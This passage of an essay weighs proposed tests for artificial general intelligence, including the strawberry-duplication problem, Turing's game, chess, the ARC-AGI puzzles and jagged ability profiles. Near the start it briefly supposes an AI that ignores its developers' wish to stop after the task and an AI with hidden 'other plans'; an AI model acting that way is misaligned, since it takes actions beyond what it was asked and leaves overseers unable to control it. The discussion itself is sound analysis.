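Majumdar's formula for generality can include laboratories and time in the budget $B$, but it has no term for refusal. A system that refuses to make strawberries would presumably score zero on the performance measure $\Pi$, the same as a system that is unable to make them.

One critic of the strawberry problem argued that even a well-aligned AI would fail the full version, because an AI that cared about human life would not want to stop after making the strawberries while nearly two people die every second. It might start on a cure for cancer. Soares worries instead about an AI that understands exactly what its developers want but has other plans. Both AIs would fail the full test, but neither failure would show a lack of intelligence.

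### A thousand people for a hundred years

How much understanding the task needs is itself in dispute. In another forum discussion, one participant guessed that about a thousand people could do it in a hundred years, with computers and an advanced industrial economy behind them but mostly human labour. The plan was to grow two matching strawberries rather than print them:

1. Find a way to preserve the plate for decades or even centuries.
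2. Obtain fertilised strawberry ovules that are genetically identical and nearly identical physically. Some plants produce several embryos from one seed, and crossing two highly inbred parents is another option.
3. Learn to grow the ovules into fruit without a parent plant. Researchers have done something similar with tomatoes.
4. Cut the strawberry's genome down to the minimum, and redesign it for an environment where almost nothing varies, such as darkness, constant temperature and near-weightlessness.
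5. Give the cells a trigger, perhaps light, without which they can't divide.
6. Test and correct the process until it gives the same result every time, then grow two strawberries and put them on the plate.

The participant did not think people are confused about how to proceed. The work would be hard because it involves an enormous number of small facts about the real world, many of which would apply only to the chosen strawberry.

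Another participant found this hard to believe, and thought people are extremely confused about how to make two such strawberries. The simplest method might involve nanotechnology or something equally strange. The participant suggested that anyone who could do it could probably mass-produce human beings that match cell for cell without much more difficulty.

A more specific objection was that growth is chaotic. A slightly misplaced cell displaces its neighbours when it divides, and the error grows. Even without that effect, the accuracy needed is extreme. For illustration, suppose that a strawberry had a million cells and that each independently had a 99.9999 percent chance of matching its counterpart. The chance that all of them matched would be

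$$0.999999^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

so nearly two attempts in three would fail. A fixed recipe could hardly be good enough, and the growers would need to watch the cells and correct them as they developed. The plan's author accepted this, suggesting that light could release growth hormone at precise points inside the fruit. The author also expected the plan to fail as written, and thought that researchers would find better approaches along the way.

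If the hundred-year estimate is roughly right, the test mostly measures how much experimental work has been done. Suppose that sixty of the hundred years were spent thinking and forty waiting for fruit to grow. A machine that thought instantly would still need forty years, unless it could run more experiments at once or learn more from each one. A system might be far more intelligent than the thousand researchers and still not have duplicated a strawberry after a decade.

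If people are deeply confused, adding more researchers or years might not help until someone has a new idea. Success would then be much better evidence of insight. But we also couldn't tell how far above human level the test is, because nobody can estimate how hard it will be to find an idea they haven't had.

The hundred-year figure is a guess, and the concession about constant correction makes the plan look less like routine work. Still, the two views are closer than they sound. A good theory of how fruit develops would let researchers skip thousands of experiments, but they would probably have to run thousands to arrive at it. The test would therefore measure both theoretical insight and experimental work, in unknown proportions.

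### Objections to the target

Some critics think the strawberry problem is a poor choice even for its original purpose. The critic who expected a kind AI to fail also called it an unnatural target. This critic expects AI systems to acquire their values much as people do, by learning from rewards, and it would be very hard to raise a child to care about duplicating one strawberry and little else. Stopping afterwards seems just as unnatural, because the habits of thought that led an AI to make one strawberry would probably lead it to make another. On this view, it would be easier to build an AI that wants there to be lots of dogs, because people who care about dogs show that intelligent minds can have such a goal.

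Another critic complained that the task doesn't correspond to anything people need, and that "nothing else" has no clear boundary, since the atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere. The critic preferred Wozniak's coffee test, where it is easy to check whether the robot has affected anything outside the house.

A defender of the problem replied that "nothing else" means not steering the wider world, and that people could fill a room or a football stadium with materials for the AI to use. The defender thought the coffee test was too easy, because a robot could pass it with far less intelligence and a person could steer the robot by remote control. The strawberries stand for a single, very difficult technical job that people might need done to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI.

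That seems a fair defence of duplicating a strawberry as an alignment exercise. It doesn't support using the task as a threshold for AGI, because a system could be as capable as any human without having such a narrow and easily satisfied goal.

Soares considers turning as much of the universe as possible into diamonds a simpler task. Developers would still have to direct the AI toward a goal of their choosing, but they wouldn't need it to be corrigible, because it would never have to stop. "Diamond" is also easier to define than "strawberry" or "cellularly identical", since a diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice.

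A commenter disagreed, saying the strawberries were probably easier. Duplicating them takes little space and limited time, and the materials can sit next to the machine. Converting the universe to diamond would mean digging through every kind of matter, overcoming everyone who objected, and perhaps dealing with black holes. Soares was comparing how hard it is to give an AI each goal, while the commenter was comparing how hard it is to carry each one out, so they could both be right. The diamond problem, which Soares considered simpler, would set an even higher bar for AGI than the strawberries.

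## What passing a single test shows

Any test judged only by its result has the same weakness as the plate-of-strawberries test, since a success may owe more to the engineers than to the machine. There is still a good argument that success at the right task could be a sufficient condition for general intelligence, and that argument starts with conversation.

### Turing's game and Dennett's quick probe

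In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too vague and proposed replacing it with a game. He started from a party game in which a questioner sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the questioner, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. In the usual modern version, the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is the person.

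Typing hides appearance and voice, and the judge can raise any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the questioner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and then for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, 105,621, comes after about thirty seconds and is too low by 100. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the respondent was a machine. Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream, and noted that people rarely gave reasons for these claims.

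Turing meant winning the imitation game to be sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a machine can think. A machine might think so differently from people that it would lose, but he argued that this wouldn't matter if some machine did win.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's game in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) as a "quick probe", a small test that is good evidence about many things nobody has tested. He compared it to calling a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all four almost certainly has much else, because keeping them going takes many people and a lot of money. In the same way, Dennett thought, anything that could win Turing's game could also do indefinitely many other intelligent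 things.

One of his examples, taken from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, shows why. In "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", "they" means the group, but with "feared" in place of "advocated" it means the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about committees and demonstrators. A judge can bring up thousands of such things, and nobody could prepare a machine for each one separately.

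Dennett saw that a city could cheat on the test. Great Falls, Montana, could hire some musicians, athletes and a cook, and borrow a Rembrandt, though he couldn't think why it would bother. But AI companies have strong reasons to pass famous tests, so the comparison applies less well to them.

The term *AI-complete*, which Agüera y Arcas applied to language, expresses a related idea. Computer scientists adapted it from *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and every problem in NP can be quickly translated into any NP-complete problem. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Similarly, a machine that could do an AI-complete task is supposed to be able to do everything else that human intelligence can do.

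Mathematicians have proved that many problems are NP-complete, but no one has a comparable proof that a task is AI-complete, because "everything that human intelligence can do" has no exact definition. Turing's game probably comes closest to an AI-complete task, since the judge can include any task that fits into typed messages, such as writing a proof or finding the flaw in a contract. But it tests only the abilities that the judge thinks to ask about.

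Translation was another favourite candidate. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no imaginable program could work out that the "pen" in "The box was in the pen" is a child's playpen, because that requires knowing how big boxes and pens are. By the late 2010s, programs that could only translate were good enough for everyday use, though they still mistranslated some sentences of this kind.

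### Whether a narrow route exists

The argument for a sufficient test can be written in four steps:

1. Nothing could do this task without a broad range of human abilities.
2. Anything with that range of abilities is an AGI.
3. This system has done the task.
4. Therefore this system is an AGI.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Step 2 is more or less a definition, and observers can check step 3. Step 1 is the difficult premise. It amounts to the claim that the task has no *narrow route*, a method that works for this task and little else.

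Step 1 is a claim about every possible method of doing the task, including ones no one has thought of yet, but people usually support it by looking at just one, the human method. Chess, for example, seems to require concentration, planning ahead and learning from mistakes because a person needs all three to play it well.

A test can still be useful if step 1 is only nearly true. Let $G$ stand for "the system is generally intelligent". By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds of $G$ as follows:

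$$\frac{P(G\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }G\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid G)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }G)}$$

Suppose that before a test, you think there is a 10 percent chance that a system is generally intelligent, and a 90 percent chance that it would pass if it were. If only 1 percent of narrow systems would pass, a pass raises your estimate to 91 percent. If 30 percent of them would pass, it raises your estimate only to 25 percent. The share of narrow systems that would pass goes up when people start building systems for the test.

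### Block's machine and a fallacy

The philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme narrow route in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It is a machine that would pass an hour's Turing test by looking up every reply:

1. Programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible.
2. The judge types a remark. The machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line.
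3. The judge replies. The machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, prints the fourth, and carries on in this way for an hour.

The machine's replies would always be sensible, but Block thought it would be only about as intelligent as a toaster, because all the intelligence in the conversation would belong to the programmers.

No one could build it. Even if a judge had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would give

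$$1{,}000^{30}=10^{90}$$

possible conversations, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block knew this, and his argument didn't depend on building the machine. If we can imagine something that gives all the right replies and is still not intelligent, then intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its replies.

Dennett was concerned with what could really exist, so he could accept the thought experiment and keep his quick probe. That seems right, but it makes step 1 a prediction that engineers can't build anything short of a general intelligence that holds a conversation, rather than a truth of logic. That prediction could be wrong. Instead of storing every conversation, a practical shortcut could store a great deal of text in compressed form and recombine the pieces, which is roughly what sceptics think language models do.

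Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects more generally that inferring a method from a success is the logical fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it. Likewise, a generally intelligent system would pass the test, but so might one whose method works only for that test.

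One of Roitblat's examples is a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one black square and one red one, but the missing corners are the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both would answer "no", but on a much larger board the computer's search would take far too long, while the person could use the same colour argument just as quickly.

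Roitblat concludes that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. That is too strong if it means that success is no evidence of the method used. People reasonably infer rain from wet streets when street washing is rare, and an examiner who can change the size of the board can rule out some methods. But the inference depends on knowing which other methods are available, and the history of AI tests shows that people have been bad at guessing them.

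### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, argued in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has far too many possible games for a computer to examine them all, so it seemed to them that a strong program would have to judge which few moves were worth considering, as people do.

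In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. As Roitblat explains, successful chess programs turn the game into the much simpler problem of searching a tree. The program lists its possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own next moves, and so on for many turns. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the move that leads to the best one, assuming the opponent also plays well. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second on purpose-built chips. Its engineers and the grandmasters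 who advised them supplied much of the chess knowledge it used to score positions and choose opening moves.

So step 1 was false for chess. The argument for it relied on a human limitation, that people need judgement to play well because they can't examine millions of positions. A fast enough machine could manage with much less. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His revision was reasonable because everyone could see how the machine had won, though critics of AI sceptics often call such revisions moving the goalposts.

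### The Turing test

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He presented this as a forecast, not a pass mark, but many later experiments have kept the five-minute limit.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run a series of these experiments. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), members of the public chatted online with either a person or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) repeated this as a controlled experiment, with the analysis planned and registered in advance. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the version closest to Turing's, in which each judge talked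 for five minutes to a person and a machine at the same time and had to decide which was the person. It tested two separate groups of participants. The table shows how often judges took each partner for a human. ELIZA, the comparison in all three studies, is a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words back into questions.

| Year | Judges talked to | Best language model | ELIZA | Real people |
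|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | one partner | GPT-4, 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024 | one partner | GPT-4, 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025 | a person and a machine | GPT-4.5, 73% | 23% | 27% when paired with GPT-4.5 |

In the 2025 experiment, judges guessing at random would have been right half the time. Judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person did much worse, usually picking the model as the human. They picked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, 56 percent of the time, which wasn't significantly different from chance. Both models therefore passed the test.

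Jones and Bergen had helped it by telling both models to adopt a humanlike persona. GPT-4o and ELIZA served as baselines, and GPT-4o scored 21 percent, slightly below ELIZA. GPT-4o could write working programs and summarise legal documents, and ELIZA could do neither. The test seems to measure how well a system imitates a person's manner in a short chat. It does not measure the range of what a system can do, since it gave these two about the same score.

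The judges' own explanations support this. Jones and Bergen report that judges in the 2023 experiment based 35 percent of their decisions on linguistic style and 27 percent on social and emotional traits. Few judges seem to have used their five minutes to probe for knowledge or reasoning. Dennett's argument depends on such probing, and he had complained about weakened versions of the test that lack it.

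GPT-4.5 could do many other intelligent things, as Dennett would have predicted, and this distinguishes language models from Deep Blue. That supports the quick probe, but people knew about those abilities from using the model for other work, and the chats added little. A test that lasted for hours, with expert judges who could ask about anything, would be much stronger evidence, and it would also be closer to a set of many tests than to a single one.

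### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to block narrow ways of passing. He regards intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so he wanted tasks that nobody could have practised. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. Each has a different rule, and the foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private.

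The foundation has since replaced the puzzles twice, as machines improved. According to a 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, o3 scored 2.9 percent on the second version soon after its release. ARC Prize's results page puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at or near the top on all three versions.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Early machine score | GPT-6.2 |
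|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule; takes a person about 30 seconds | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules; takes about 5 minutes | 2.9% (April 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions or a stated goal | under 1% (March 2026) | 100% |

Narrow methods can solve some of the grid puzzles too. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20 percent by using brute force to try combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The same network scored only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a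 program that has no neural network and costs a small fraction of a cent per puzzle.

These scores are far from a pass, but they show that a system can get a middling score with very little general ability, and that the score such a system can reach has been rising. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network of just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The best system in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent on the private puzzles.

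Higher scores can come from practice on similar puzzles, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same type and solve them, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so few of the private puzzles would be unlike any the model had seen. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, which received the grids only as numbers, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles before, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

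Human engineering also contributes to test scores. Four teams in the 2026 contest scored above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and the best reached 91.25 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. The system uses an open language model that can do many other things. Frieder added several agents that write and test programs for each puzzle, another agent that revises their answers, and further training on records of earlier attempts. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many such choices rather than to any single one.

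The successive versions also allow a direct check on the quick-probe idea. People who can do the grid puzzles can generally learn the games as well. If the same were true of machines, a high score on the first two versions would predict a high score on the third. ARC Prize's results show that it often doesn't:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
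| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored almost the same on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles but very differently on the games. Part of the gap may be due to the software that connected each model to the games, which has a large effect on scores. But anyone who had used ARC-AGI-2 to judge the models' wider ability to learn would have been badly wrong about at least one of them.

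### What a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nothing explains what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people that set the human standard for 135 games.

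The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. A machine that tries things at random uses many actions and scores badly, even if it eventually wins. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a system beats the benchmark when it needs no more actions than people do, on average, in private games it has not seen before. Only actions in the game count, so a machine can reason for any length of time between moves. The best run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost about $19,000.

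In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation could also see part of how Astra played, because the model wrote down each game's rules as it discovered them, in its own compact shorthand, and used these notes to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This partly answers Roitblat's objection, since examiners no longer have to infer the method from the score alone. The foundation had studied weaker models in the same way in the spring. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it went through 160 recorded games and the accompanying reasoning, although both models had scored below half a percent.

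It is less clear exactly what passed, because Astra's 99.9 percent depended on the adapter that preserved its reasoning. It scored much lower on the foundation's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it, according to Faisal, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2 percent.

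OpenAI had already complained about the standard software in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), arguing that a model does better when it can remember what it has already done. That is a fair point, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The standard software is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter is probably a better guide to what the models can do in practice.

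The foundation's caution about perfect scores follows from its definition of AGI, the ability to learn *any* skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It uses the puzzles to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard. When it published the human results for its games in April 2026, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and offered the data as proof. Five months later the gap on those games had nearly closed, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the foundation was still not claiming AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

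This is consistent, because low scores in April could show that AI systems lacked a skill that people have, while high scores in September could show only that they had acquired it. The foundation treats passing each version as necessary for AGI and has never claimed that passing one is sufficient, though the name "ARC-AGI" suggests that it is. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task", and thinks the main open question is how robustly the model can build such descriptions of a new situation elsewhere.

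Astra's result is much stronger evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory, because Deep Blue's engineers knew for years which game it would play, while Astra had to work out unfamiliar ones. But Astra's games are all small, nothing in them changes until the player moves, and each level has a definite way to win. Learning a job from vague instructions and occasional feedback has none of these features.

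### Coffee, jobs and lectures

Three other well-known proposals try to close narrow routes by moving the test into ordinary life.

Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's home. It has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it has never seen and discover where the owner keeps the filters. By 2025 robots had made coffee with machines they had practised on, and some could tidy kitchens that were new to them. As of late 2026, no public demonstration seems to have met all of Wozniak's conditions. A robot trained only on household chores might well pass one day and still be unable to write a letter.

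The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. Machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. Passing would be very strong evidence of general intelligence, because it is hard to imagine a machine doing nearly all of those jobs by narrow methods, as it might do a single job. But the employment test combines thousands of tests. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, AI in spring 2026 could automate work, mainly programming, in fields that the underlying model knew well and where a computer could check the results exactly. Many other uses were still too expensive or impractical. Nilsson's test would score this as a share of jobs, and he didn't need to say what share would count as AGI.

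In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree. The test adds learning across subjects over several years, which an afternoon exam cannot cover. Chatbots can pass many university exams, but their training already covered most of the material. In 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot, Xueba 01, to a four-year doctoral programme in drama.

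## What failing a single test shows

If Xueba 01 fails its doctorate in drama, we can't conclude much about its intelligence, because most people would fail too. Failing at something nearly everyone can do seems more serious. Kamradt's rule treats any such failure as ruling out AGI, which is right only if every general intelligence must be able to do what people find easy.

### The Seagull Test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Neither is staying up, because clouds and balloons do that, or having wings and feathers, because penguins have both and can't fly. So they give up on a definition and adopt a test. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and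 an inventor's machine on another, and they can run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they agree that the machine flies.

Anything that passes the Seagull Test can certainly fly, but a helicopter, a jet, a bat or a hummingbird would fail it. The philosophers know this and assure inventors that failing "proves nothing".

French agreed that any machine that won Turing's game would be intelligent, but thought the game tested for human intelligence in particular. French (2000) still called it "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of machines in general.

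His evidence was a kind of question he called *subcognitive*, which reveals the unconscious associations people pick up by living a human life. For example, a judge could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most English speakers would give it a very low score, because it reminds them of "ugh" and "blob". "Flugly" is a rather good name for a teddy bear, because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly". The judge could ask a group of people such questions the day before the test, put the same questions to both contestants, and pick as the human whichever contestant's answers were closer to the group's average.

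French also imagined a person exactly like us except that their eyes were on their knees. Riding a bicycle, crawling and wearing long trousers would all be different for this person, so their associations would differ from ours. Enough questions would reveal the difference, even though the position of a person's eyes has nothing to do with intelligence.

He expected that no machine could answer such questions like a human without having lived like one. That now looks too strong, because GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test without having lived like a human, although few judges seem to have asked it such devious questions. His more important point, which holds up better, is that a question can reveal what a respondent is made of, or what its life has been like, without revealing how well it thinks.

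Letter counting is partly a question of this kind, because a language model receives "strawberry" as chunks rather than individual letters. Someone who had learned English entirely by ear would be in a similar position. They could argue a case in court but couldn't say how many r's are in "strawberry", because its sound doesn't reveal that one r is doubled.

The comparison is limited because "Flugblogs" has no correct score, only a typical one, whereas a model that counts two r's in "strawberry" is wrong. The chunks also don't seem to explain most of the mistakes that models make with ordinary words. The person who had learned English by ear would presumably say "I don't know", so French's argument is a good excuse for a model that can't count the letters, but a poor one for a model that confidently gives the wrong number.

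### The argument against failure as disproof

People who treat a simple failure as proof that a system isn't an AGI are relying on two premises:

1. Every AGI can do this task.
2. This system can't do it.

If both are true, the system isn't an AGI. The second is less simple than it looks, since a system may fail because it lacks the means or refuses to try, but most of the dispute is about the first. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the fullest case against it. They call an intelligence *familiar* if it works and behaves like ours, and *strange* if it combines strengths and weaknesses in a pattern we aren't used to. Their argument goes roughly like this:

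1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. It is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments.
2. There are so many possible goals and environments that any way of weighing them against one another is arbitrary. Intelligence therefore has no single scale.
3. Every intelligent system has blind spots, which depend on how it works and what shaped it.
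4. AI works very differently from human brains, so even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at things that people find obvious.
5. Such a failure therefore doesn't show, on its own, that a system lacks general intelligence.

Someone who defines AGI as the ability to do everything people can do will reject step 1, because a system that can't count r's doesn't meet that definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such definitions too centred on humans. A dolphin could just as fairly count our inability to communicate by echolocation against our intelligence. This is a good objection to using the pattern of human abilities as the measure of intelligence in general, but a weaker one to definitions like OpenAI's, which are about doing human work. Employers have a practical reason to care about the tasks that humans need done.

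For step 2, they imagine someone who lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight and combines a system's results into one score. The system might score 3.56 under that scoring model, but an equally reasonable one would give a very different result. The research group Epoch AI does something similar on a small scale by combining benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Which system ranks higher overall therefore depends on how much weight mathematics gets.

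But a rough scale can still be useful. If systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others, failing one task is some evidence that a system will do badly on others, even if nobody can justify an exact ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard.

Their main evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from *adversarial examples*, such as photographs altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program labels them as something else entirely. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who have taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle to an optical illusion,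 which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. On a single scale of intelligence, by contrast, the mistake would put a program far below us.

The comparison with illusions leaves out that people can often learn where their blind spots are and work around them. A person who learns that two lines in an illusion are the same length will still see one as longer, but can measure them and stop trusting their eyes. In 2024, however, ChatGPT kept counting two r's in "strawberry" even after a user had spelled the word out for it.

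Step 5 seems right as long as it keeps the words "on its own". In their conclusion, Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and say that sceptics can't justifiably use one bizarre failure as evidence against general intelligence at all. They say the same about enthusiasts who cite a high score on an IQ test. That is too strong, because a failure can be evidence without being proof. How much it counts depends on how often generally intelligent systems would fail in the same way.

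### Jagged profiles in late 2026

A system's *ability profile* is how well it performs across many kinds of task. The profile is *jagged* if it has very high and very low points where a human's would be more even. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the best AI systems should have jagged profiles, as they did in late 2026.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, and a computer has checked every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Earlier that year, AI solved the unit distance problem, the mathematician Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance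 apart. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz says the solution joined two parts of mathematics in a new way, which people would find beautiful if a human had done it.

In the same month as the Riemann proof, Epoch AI published results from giving six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

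The tasks were ordinary office work for a research group. The October round had 11 of them, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised it in *The Epoch Brief* with the words "not yet". The same newsletter reported that the best models were winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic level of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, after struggling to win at all six months earlier.

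*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Formal proofs are the extreme case of easy grading, because a program can check them. A developer can therefore reward a model for millions of correct steps in mathematics, but has no comparable way to reward it for noticing which finding in a report matters.

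The contrast has some limits as evidence. Epoch compared the models with its own staff, and most people couldn't meet that standard either, so the results don't show that the models lack an ability everyone has. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. The proof also came from a model working on one problem with an expert's guidance. Even so, the profile is odd by human standards, because you would expect someone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to pick out the main point of a short report.

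In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there and calls it "Jagged AGI". He also thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than before, because they are no longer simple errors. If he is right, a single short question is becoming a worse guide to what the best models can't do, since their weaknesses show up mostly in long, loosely defined work.

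### Walk or drive?

Simple errors by chatbots were still easy to find in early 2026. In February, a user of the social network Mastodon told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Tokens can't explain this mistake, because the question doesn't involve spelling. Any of these chatbots could also have said that you need a car at a car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times with each of six sets of instructions. Without instructions, the model never gave the right answer. When Jo gave it a role as an adviser and told it about the user, including that the car was parked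 in the driveway, it was right 6 of the 20 times.

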